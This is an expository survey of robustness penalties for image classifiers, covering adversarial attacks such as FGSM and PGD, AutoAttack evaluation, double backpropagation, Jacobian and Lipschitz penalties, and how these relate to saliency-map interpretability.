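# Training deep networks with a robustness penalty, and what it does for robustness and interpretability

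## The basic ideas behind adversarial attacks, robustness penalties and interpretability

Neural networks that classify images have two well-known weaknesses. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give the wrong answer, and it is hard to find out why a network gives any particular answer. The most reliable remedy for the first weakness is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered in this way. Adversarial training is slow because the training program has to compute new alterations for every batch.

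Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An idea that goes back to 1992 is to add a second term to the loss that grows when the output changes a lot in response to small changes in the input. This takes less computation than generating attacks. Can it make a network both harder to fool and easier to understand?

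The hope that one penalty term could improve both robustness and interpretability rests on the input gradient, which gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss (or the score of a class) changes when that value changes. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that many attacks use this gradient to choose which pixels to alter. Researchers also display the gradient as a picture to explain a prediction, and in ordinary networks that picture is mostly noise. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the noise and the vulnerability might be one problem.

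### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a network correctly assigns a picture x to class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as another picture z that the network does not assign to c, whose distance from x is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation limit, and which is a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

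The changes an attack may make depend on how one measures distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 4/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows all of them to move by 8 levels at once, for an l2 distance of about 1.74. An l2 limit of 0.5, common for the same pictures, rules that out but allows a single value to change by half its range.

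Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The l-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows with n. Deep networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

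x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. When FGSM could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, one of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the pictures it produced from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

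xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step. Π is a projection, which moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit, and a careful attacker runs it several times. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps.

Both attacks need the network's gradient, which an attacker may not have. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the gradient of the network under attack. Without that access, the attacker can query the network, train a substitute on its outputs, and craft adversarial examples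 against the substitute. These transferred attacks are weaker, but they often succeed because pictures that fool one network tend to fool others. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against white-box ones. The difference is particularly important when evaluating penalties, because the penalised networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez resisted transferred examples well but seemed vulnerable to white-box attack.

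### Adversarial training and its inner loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, and E is the average over pictures and labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum the trainer looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. If we could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough maximum loss for a picture would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of that picture fools the network.

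Finding the exact perturbation that maximizes a deep network's loss takes too much computation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. PGD finds one of them. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case among attacks that follow gradients. An isolated higher peak could still exist where gradients do not lead.

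Training on random changes does not replace searching for changes that fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM pictures, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM pictures reduced this to 17.9%. Random noise is as likely to move a picture away from a misclassification as towards one, so the network learns little from most of it. The 17.9% figure applies only to FGSM, the one-step attack used in training.

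Searching for the worst perturbation with PGD adds a lot of computation to training. Ordinary training runs each batch forward and then backward through the network to find out how to change the weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward run to find out how to change the pictures, and the steps can't run in parallel because each begins where the last ended. With K steps, training takes roughly K + 1 times the computation, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The trainer can't reuse the altered pictures in the next round, because the weights have changed by then, and the worst perturbation with them. Shafahi and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418, about seven times as long. Training on FGSM pictures needs only one such step, so an epoch, a full run through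 the training data, takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

### Three kinds of robustness penalty

A robustness penalty leaves the ordinary loss in place and adds to it:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · (sensitivity to the input)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to low sensitivity relative to accuracy. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. As λ grows, training makes the output change less, even if that lowers accuracy on the training pictures. Researchers have measured sensitivity in quite different ways, and whether a penalty avoids generating attacks depends on the measure used.

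**Clean-input penalties** use only the unaltered training images. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the sum of the squared entries of the input gradient. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalized the sum of their absolute values. Multiplied by ε, this sum approximates the most that the loss can rise within a small l-infinity limit, but the approximation is good only if the gradient changes little within that limit. The penalty adds computation because training must differentiate through the input gradient, a procedure called double backpropagation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five for their penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

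**Nearby-point penalties** also look at the network a short way off. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared the input gradient at x with the input gradient at x + hz, where h is a small distance and z a direction:

sensitivity = (1/h²) · E‖∇ₓ L(x + hz) − ∇ₓ L(x)‖²

A large difference means that the loss is strongly curved around x, so the gradient at x poorly predicts how the loss changes a few brightness levels away. The direction from x to the second point can be random, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred one where they expected high curvature, because the loss curves sharply along only a few directions. Either way, a rule fixes the second point in advance, without an iterative search for the point where the loss is highest.

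**Worst-case penalties** bring the hunt back. The method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, known as TRADES, has this form for two classes:

φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ)

Here f(x) is the network's score, y is +1 or −1, and φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The left-hand term rewards correct answers. The right-hand term is large if some nearby x′ gets a score that disagrees with the score of x, regardless of the correct label. λ divides the argument of φ here, so a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. Although the right-hand term is written as a penalty, computing its "max" requires the same kind of inner loop as adversarial training, and the resulting x′ is an adversarial example or something very like one.

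Success with TRADES is therefore little evidence that a penalty can replace the search for perturbations. Testing that requires clean-input or nearby-point penalties, which can both be called attack-free penalties.

### What a robustness figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on the attack used. A better attack may succeed on a picture where another failed, so measured robust accuracy can be too high for the pictures tested, but not too low. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, which could be mistaken for partial robustness, but only 0.2% under PGD-20.

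Researchers used to choose and tune their own attacks, often on their own defences, and the results were unreliable. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choice away. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- The first is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy for 100 steps and sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls.
- A second run of the same algorithm raises a different loss, one that stays the same if somebody multiplies all the network's scores by a constant. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
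- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. It combines several attacks because each can fail badly on its own. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under all four. When a network is nearly certain of its answers, the cross-entropy gradient can shrink to zero. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the gradient is a poor guide for the attack. Of 49 published networks without random components, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers, 13 of them by more than ten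 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their trust in PGD was roughly justified for that network. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack designed specifically against that defence.

A network's measured robustness depends as much on the limit as on the attack. Under AutoAttack, one network trained by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, keeps 72.04% accuracy at 1/255, 66.20% at 2/255 and 51.58% at 4/255. For another network, on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. A claim that a network is "50% robust" can't be interpreted without knowing the attack, the norm and the limit, and two such figures are comparable only if all three and the test pictures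 match.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The other half of the question is harder to measure, partly because authors use "interpretable" for at least three different properties.

People most often call a network interpretable because its saliency map looks sensible. A saliency map is a picture of how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, and the simplest one shows the absolute value of the input gradient at each pixel. For a photo of a dog on grass, the map looks sensible if the bright areas fall on the dog and not on the grass. People usually judge this by eye. Goodfellow and colleagues made an early judgement of this kind about a network's weights, which looked "significantly more localized and interpretable" in their pictures after adversarial training.

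A stricter meaning is that the explanation is faithful, so it correctly shows what the decision depends on, and stable, so it does not change when nothing relevant has changed. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) defines an interpretable model as one that gives explanations in a form people can understand, and separately requires an explanation to provide reliable information about the model's decision rule. He retells a hospital case that shows why reliability matters. A system had learned from patient records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The developers noticed this dangerous rule because they could read the system's rules. An explanation that left out asthma could have looked reasonable while hiding the danger.

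An explanation map can look clean without being faithful to the model. Some methods average or otherwise smooth the input gradient to get a cleaner map, and Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that smoothing away background noise may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Noack and colleagues cite tests that a sound method should pass. For instance, its maps should change if the model is altered, but not merely because every input has shifted by the same constant. Several popular methods fail such tests, and attackers can manipulate explanations as well as predictions. The raw input gradient exactly describes the effect of very small input changes, but Ross notes that it can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes.

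In the most demanding sense, a network is interpretable if people can reverse-engineer its mechanism, meaning that they can say what its parts compute and how these combine. They might do this by isolating a circuit, a subset of components that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated degree. One obstacle is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Saliency maps cannot show whether a network has superposition, because they relate only the input to the output. Two networks could compute the same function, one with overlapping features and one without, and their input gradients would be identical at every point. A faithful saliency map could also look like noise even when people have traced the network's mechanism completely, if that mechanism relies on pixel patterns that look like noise to them.

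## 1992 to 2017: penalties on a network's sensitivity to its input

### Double backpropagation

The idea of penalising sensitivity to the input is about twenty years older than the research on adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to generalise better, meaning to do well on examples outside the training data. They reasoned that a small change to an input should normally leave the output alone, and that training could enforce this directly. They had already tried the idea on character recognition in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991). Their loss has the form

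L(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓ L(x)‖₂²

where ‖·‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries. L was a squared error in their work, and Ross and Doshi-Velez later replaced it with the cross-entropy. Drucker and Le Cun reported significant improvements with several architectures and test sets. Their networks also ended up with smaller weights than ordinary ones.

Weight decay, an older and much simpler method, penalises the weights themselves. It works well for linear models, where the weights are the derivatives. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, pointed out that this equivalence fails in nonlinear networks. A neuron with an S-shaped response and large weights has a huge derivative near the middle of the S and almost none further out, so the size of the weights is a poor guide to sensitivity. Training with random noise targets sensitivity, but only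 through random samples, whereas double backpropagation computes it exactly from one clean input.

To differentiate through the input gradient, Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the network's forward run and its backward run as one long network of twice the depth, and applies ordinary backpropagation to that. For a network with L layers, each training step then goes as follows:

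1. Run the input forward through the L layers and store the values at each layer.
2. Run backward from the loss through all L layers to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, and from it the penalty.
3. Differentiate the penalty through the computation of step 2. Because step 2 ran from the loss to the pixels, this pass runs the other way, from the pixels to the last layer.
4. Differentiate through step 1, from the last layer back to the first. This pass is necessary because the slopes used in step 2 depend on the values stored in step 1.

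Each weight is used in both step 1 and step 2, so it gets two corrections, which the program adds together. Most of the computing time goes into multiplying by the layers' weights. For a network with L layers, Etmann counts 4L − 1 of these multiplications with the penalty and 2L − 1 without it, so a ten-layer network needs 39 instead of 19. That is about twice the work, somewhat less than Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues estimate. Part of the reduction comes from reusing step 2, which also computes most of what is needed to train on the ordinary loss.

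Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has a slope of 0 or 1, so the gradient of each class score is constant within a region around the input and jumps where a unit switches on or off. A penalty computed at one input does not measure how close the next jump is. The penalty also jumps as the weights change, which could disrupt training. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths out these jumps, and demonstrates this on a toy network fitted to a sine curve.

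Flake and Pearlmutter showed in the 1990s that the exact derivatives take only a constant multiple of the normal computing time. Researchers who first wanted to use gradient penalties against adversarial examples still found the second derivative hard to compute. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), which gives its own exact algorithm, they used approximations instead, such as penalising each layer separately. Automatic differentiation has since made the exact version easy to program.

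### When a penalty is the same thing as protection

For some linear models, adding a penalty is provably the same as preparing for a worst case. A support vector machine separates two classes by the sign of a linear score, w·x − b. Its loss for a training point with label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y(w·x − b)), which is zero if the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and otherwise increases linearly as y(w·x − b) falls. Standard training adds a penalty on the size of w.

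Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is equivalent to training without the penalty while an opponent moves the training points. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes the two equivalent problems compactly:

min over w, b of λ‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b))

min over w, b of max over δ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) − b)), where Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖* ≤ λ

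The star marks the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector u is the largest value that u·v can take when v has size at most 1 in the original norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, while the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the l-infinity norm are duals of each other.

The equivalence holds because the opponent can raise the total loss by λ‖w‖ and no more. Moving the points by a total of λ lowers their scores by at most λ‖w‖ in total, and the loss never rises faster than the score falls. The opponent reaches this limit by moving one misclassified point by the full λ, because the loss on such a point rises exactly as fast as its score falls. The theorem requires that no linear rule separates the training data perfectly, which guarantees that such a point exists.

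The opponent here is weaker than the attackers of the previous section, who may change every picture by up to ε. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits for each point overly conservative, because they allow the worst case to happen at every point at once. With separate limits, the penalty for a linear model moves inside the loss, giving max(0, 1 − y(w·x − b) + ε‖w‖*) if the limit is in the norm ‖·‖. A point far enough on the correct side then adds nothing to the loss. The theorem therefore shows that a penalty can be an exact substitute for a search, but not that ordinary weight penalties protect against adversarial examples.

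*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) lists similar results for linear regression, where penalties on the l1 or l2 norm of the coefficients correspond to protection against disturbances of the data. All these proofs depend on linearity, because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every input.

### From the worst loss to a gradient penalty

A deep network is not linear, but one can pretend that it is over a short distance. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, started from the same minimum over a maximum that Mądry and colleagues later used for adversarial training. They replaced the loss near x by its tangent, its first-order Taylor approximation. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x). Then

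L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker chooses each δᵢ between −ε and ε independently of the others. The best choice is δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which adds ε|gᵢ|. Summing over all the values in the picture gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

The chosen δ is exactly the FGSM step. The maximisation has disappeared, because the tangent's worst case has a formula.

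With an l2 limit, the attacker does best by moving along the gradient, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. With an l1 limit, the attacker does best by changing only the pixel value with the largest derivative, which raises the loss by ε times that derivative. In general, the matching penalty for an attack limited in the lp norm is on the dual norm of the gradient, lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Lyu and colleagues preferred the l2 version. They thought the l1 penalty was unnatural because it treats directions in the input space unequally, and they disliked the l-infinity penalty because it acts on only one entry of the gradient. In practice, they computed the perturbation from the gradient and trained on the perturbed input, rather than differentiating the penalty. This method roughly doubled the training time. By the definitions used here, it is one-step adversarial training, even though a penalty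 motivated it.

They also looked at what their l2 perturbations did to handwritten digits. At normal strength, the digits looked unchanged. At ten times that strength, the perturbation erased the bottom right corner of a 2, turning it into a 7, and extended a 3 into an 8. The perturbation was still hard to interpret when viewed on its own.

The tangent approximation can be checked against the exact worst-case loss for a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and an input (1, 0.5) with label +1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the score. Here m = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the clean loss is 0.201. An l-infinity attacker lowers the first value by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε and gives an exact worst-case loss of log(1 + e^(−1.5 + 3ε)).

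The penalty requires the input gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^1.5) = −0.182, so the gradient is −0.182 × (2, −1) = (−0.365, 0.182), and its l1 norm is 0.547.

| ε | Exact worst loss | Clean loss + ε‖g‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.256 |
| 0.3 | 0.437 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | 1.701 | 0.749 |

At ε = 0.1 the penalty form's error is under 3%. At ε = 0.5 the attacker brings the margin to zero, where the classifier is about to change its answer, and the penalty form underestimates the loss by almost a third. It is always too low in this example because the logistic loss curves upwards. An l2 attacker with ε = 0.5 does less damage. The exact worst-case loss is 0.520, and the penalty form, with ‖g‖₂ = 0.408, gives 0.405.

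A more serious problem is that training could lower a gradient penalty by making the network overconfident, without making it any harder to fool. Multiplying both weights of the same classifier by five doesn't change its answers, and it still takes a change of 0.5 to fool it on this input. But the margin rises to 7.5, the clean loss falls below 0.001, and the l1 norm of the gradient falls from 0.547 to 0.008. At ε = 0.5 the penalty form now gives 0.005, while the exact worst loss is still 0.693. In a deep network this would be gradient masking. It isn't inevitable, since small weights also lower the penalty, and the penalty also applies to inputs where the network is unsure or wrong, but low gradients alone are weak evidence of robustness.

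Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how well the approximation holds for trained networks. They first showed that, for small ε, averaging the clean loss and the loss after a one-step attack amounts to adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Training on FGSM examples corresponds to the l1 penalty, and training on l2 attacks corresponds to double backpropagation. The second correspondence is slightly inexact because Drucker and Le Cun squared the norm. Squaring makes training reduce the gradient most strongly at inputs where it is large and hardly at all where it is small, and λ can no longer be read directly as a limit on the size of the perturbation.

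They then trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with l1 and l2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training, each at many strengths. All these methods gave nearly the same curve of accuracy against vulnerability. The choice between l1 and l2 penalties mattered little because the two norms of the gradient rose and fell together. This is the best early evidence that a penalty computed from clean inputs can replace the search for adversarial examples. But the attacks were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, which is roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The linear approximation behind the penalty is most accurate at such short distances, and later work on curvature began from its errors at longer ones.

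Gradients were much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and the gap widened during training, so a low penalty at the end of training does not guarantee low sensitivity on new pictures. Training beyond the point where the test loss was lowest still improved accuracy a little, but it made the network much less robust.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. A network's initial weights usually have a typical size proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the signal at a constant strength from layer to layer, so the effect of an l-infinity attack grows like d × 1/√d = √d. They proved this for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether it holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10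 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. The gradient's l1 norm still grew like √d, though strong enough PGD training removed the growth. By this account, vulnerability comes partly from the standard way of building networks, and a penalty has to counteract that effect.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

The gradient of the loss combines the gradients of all the class scores into one vector. One can also penalise the scores separately. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used the Jacobian J, which has one row for each of the K classes and one column for each input value. They took the scores zₖ before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, and penalised the Frobenius norm, the square root of

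‖J‖_F² = Σₖ ‖∇ₓ zₖ‖₂²

They added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. Their argument for it starts from the distance to the nearest change of decision. If the scores were linear, the smallest l2 change that makes class k overtake the correct class c would be the gap between their scores divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. That norm is never more than √2 times ‖J‖_F, so the distance is at least

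d* ≥ min over k ≠ c of |z_c − zₖ| / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

The cross-entropy widens the gap in the numerator and the penalty shrinks the denominator. Unlike a penalty on the loss gradient, this one can't be lowered by multiplying all the scores by five, because the Jacobian grows by the same factor. The inequality bounds only the linear estimate of the distance, though. An actual guarantee would require the Jacobian to stay small along the whole path to the perturbed picture.

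Jakubovitz and Giryes measured this gap on MNIST. In an undefended network, the average Jacobian norm was 0.14 on clean digits and 0.188 on digits altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small change that crosses a decision boundary. The Jacobian penalty reduced these norms to 0.032 and 0.055. Adversarial training barely changed the norm on clean digits (0.141) but lowered it to 0.143 on altered ones, so it mostly stopped sensitivity from rising near the clean digits. A penalty on clean inputs does not measure this effect.

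A penalty on the full Jacobian requires a separate gradient for each of the K classes, so Jakubovitz and Giryes's description of it as one additional backpropagation step is misleading. By Etmann's count, the penalty takes 2L − 1 + K(3L − 1) operations for a network with L layers. With ten layers and ten classes, that is 309 operations, compared with 39 for double backpropagation on the loss. Merging some of the passes can save almost a third of the work in ReLU networks, but the work still grows with the number of classes, which is prohibitive for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

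A random projection gets around this. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, use the fact that if the entries of a vector v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

E‖Jv‖₂² = ‖J‖_F²

The same holds for Jᵀv when v has one entry per class, and a single backward run computes Jᵀv regardless of the number of classes. One draw of v per picture gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, and the noise averages out over many batches. Liu and colleagues credit Hoffman and colleagues with an efficient approximation of this sort. The ten-layer network then needs 48 operations instead of 309, according to Etmann's formula for penalties of this type.

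Cross-Lipschitz penalties, which Hein and Andriushchenko derived in 2017 while proving formal guarantees of robustness, compare the classes with each other:

Σⱼ Σₖ ‖∇ₓ zₖ − ∇ₓ zⱼ‖₂²

These differences matter for the decision because a change to the picture that raises every score equally leaves the predicted class the same. The Frobenius norm still counts such a change, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty ignores it. Both penalties can be computed from the same K gradients, because the cross-Lipschitz sum over distinct pairs equals K‖J‖_F² minus the squared norm of the sum of all the gradients. This weakens Jakubovitz and Giryes's objection that there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compute, 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. However, in the CIFAR-10 tests of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, strong cross-Lipschitz penalties gave a clearly worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability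 than gradient penalties did.

### Limits on each layer, and Lipschitz training in 2026

The penalties so far measure sensitivity at particular inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant bounds it across all inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant Λ if the distance between any two outputs is at most Λ times the distance between their inputs. If a network's scores have constant Λ in the l2 norm, no l2 change to the input smaller than the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2 · Λ) can alter the decision. This holds for any attack and doesn't rely on a linear approximation.

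The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. Parseval networks, as Jakubovitz and Giryes describe them, use this bound by keeping the constant of each hidden layer below 1. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs. Constraining the weights is therefore enough to control the bound, without input gradients or double backpropagation.

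The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Holding every layer's constant below 1 excludes this stable network along with many unstable ones. Calculating the whole network's constant exactly would avoid the problem, but Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, in their review of earlier work, that this is NP-hard even with two layers. They add that a small constant is not useful by itself, since the most stable function gives every picture the same output.

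Khan and colleagues still regard adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice. In their own alternative, a deep network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simple classifier picks the class of the nearest stored prototype. If no change smaller than r in the embedding can alter the decision, and the network is Λ-Lipschitz around the picture, then no change smaller than r/Λ in the picture can alter the decision.

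To keep Λ small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training pictures and penalise the network whenever the embedding moves too far relative to the size of the noise. On MNIST, networks trained this way kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while networks without the constraint almost completely failed. They call this robustness empirical, not certified, because sampling can miss violations. The largest stretch can be much greater than the samples suggest. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if a network stretches only one direction, a random sample will on average show about 1/√784, or one twenty-eighth, of that stretch.

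The prototypes are also meant to make the classifier interpretable, since a person can see which stored example decided the answer. But this explains only the last step, and it is as hard as in any other deep network to trace why the network placed a picture near one prototype and not another. The Lipschitz constraint doesn't help with this, because it limits how fast the embedding changes with the input but doesn't show what the embedding represents.

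## 2017 to 2018: the first claim that one penalty improves both

### One cause for noise and vulnerability

Smoothing methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, make noisy gradients easier to read. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the need for these methods as a symptom of a fault in the network. They suggested that an easily fooled network may also be fundamentally hard to interpret. Training a network to have smooth gradients with few extreme values should then improve both robustness and interpretability.

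The method grew out of a project that Ross describes in his thesis, in which experts marked the parts of an input that should not matter and training penalised the gradient there. Marking every pixel leads to a penalty on the whole gradient, which is double backpropagation with the cross-entropy H(y, ŷ) as the loss, where y is the correct label and ŷ the list of predicted probabilities. A variant replaces the correct label inside the penalty with a uniform label, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K:

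H(y, ŷ) + λ · ‖∇ₓ H(1/K, ŷ)‖₂²

The two penalties behave differently when the network is confident. If zₖ is the score of class k before the softmax, then

∇ₓ H(y, ŷ) = Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓ zₖ

and the uniform label puts 1/K in place of yₖ. For a network that is almost certain of the correct class, every ŷₖ − yₖ is close to zero, so the true-label penalty almost disappears however steep the scores are. With ten classes and a uniform label, the factor for the correct class is still about 0.9. On paper, the variant therefore closes the loophole of lowering the penalty through overconfidence. In practice it gave slightly lower accuracy under FGSM and sometimes destabilised training, although the true-label penalty was sometimes more sensitive to the choice of λ. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the true-label penalty to measure accuracy and the uniform-label one in their study with people.

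### Accuracy under attack

The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The data were MNIST, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers, converted to greyscale) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with two other defences:

- Adversarial training used FGSM with ε = 0.3, which on MNIST is about 77 of 255 brightness levels. It averaged the losses on clean and altered pictures.
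- Defensive distillation trains a network twice, the second time on softened probabilities from the first network instead of the correct labels.

They chose λ from a range of values by taking the one with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM pictures from a validation set, provided that the network stayed at least 97% as accurate on clean ones. This favoured the penalty somewhat, because they tuned it on the kind of attack where it later did best, while adversarial training had a single setting.

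They made FGSM pictures on an undefended network and on each defended network, then tested every network on every set. The penalised networks resisted pictures from other networks very well. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the limit used in training, but the penalty generally did better beyond it. The penalised networks also resisted TGSM, a targeted version of FGSM that steps towards a chosen wrong class.

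Ross reported in his thesis, however, that under white-box attacks the penalised networks' accuracy fell more slowly than that of undefended networks as ε grew, but faster than that of adversarially trained ones. The original paper's conclusion that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training" is therefore true at best for transferred attacks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, against both white-box attacks and attacks transferred from undefended networks.

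A comparison with distillation suggests that the remaining robustness was not just gradient masking. On MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM left the distilled network's pictures unchanged because the gradient was too small for the computer to represent, but adversarial pictures made on other networks fooled it easily. Pictures made on the penalised networks, by contrast, fooled all the other networks. Ross concluded that penalised networks have smaller but more informative gradients, so an attacker has to go further in much the same direction. The penalised networks also gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did, so training had not lowered the penalty by making them overconfident.

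This is decent evidence against the crudest kind of masking, but it doesn't show how well the networks resist an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each step. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran multi-step attacks, but they considered accuracy misleading there because the altered pictures often looked more like the target class than the original. That objection is fair when the changes are large, but much weaker when only small changes are allowed. Robust accuracy under strong multi-step attacks became the standard test soon afterwards.

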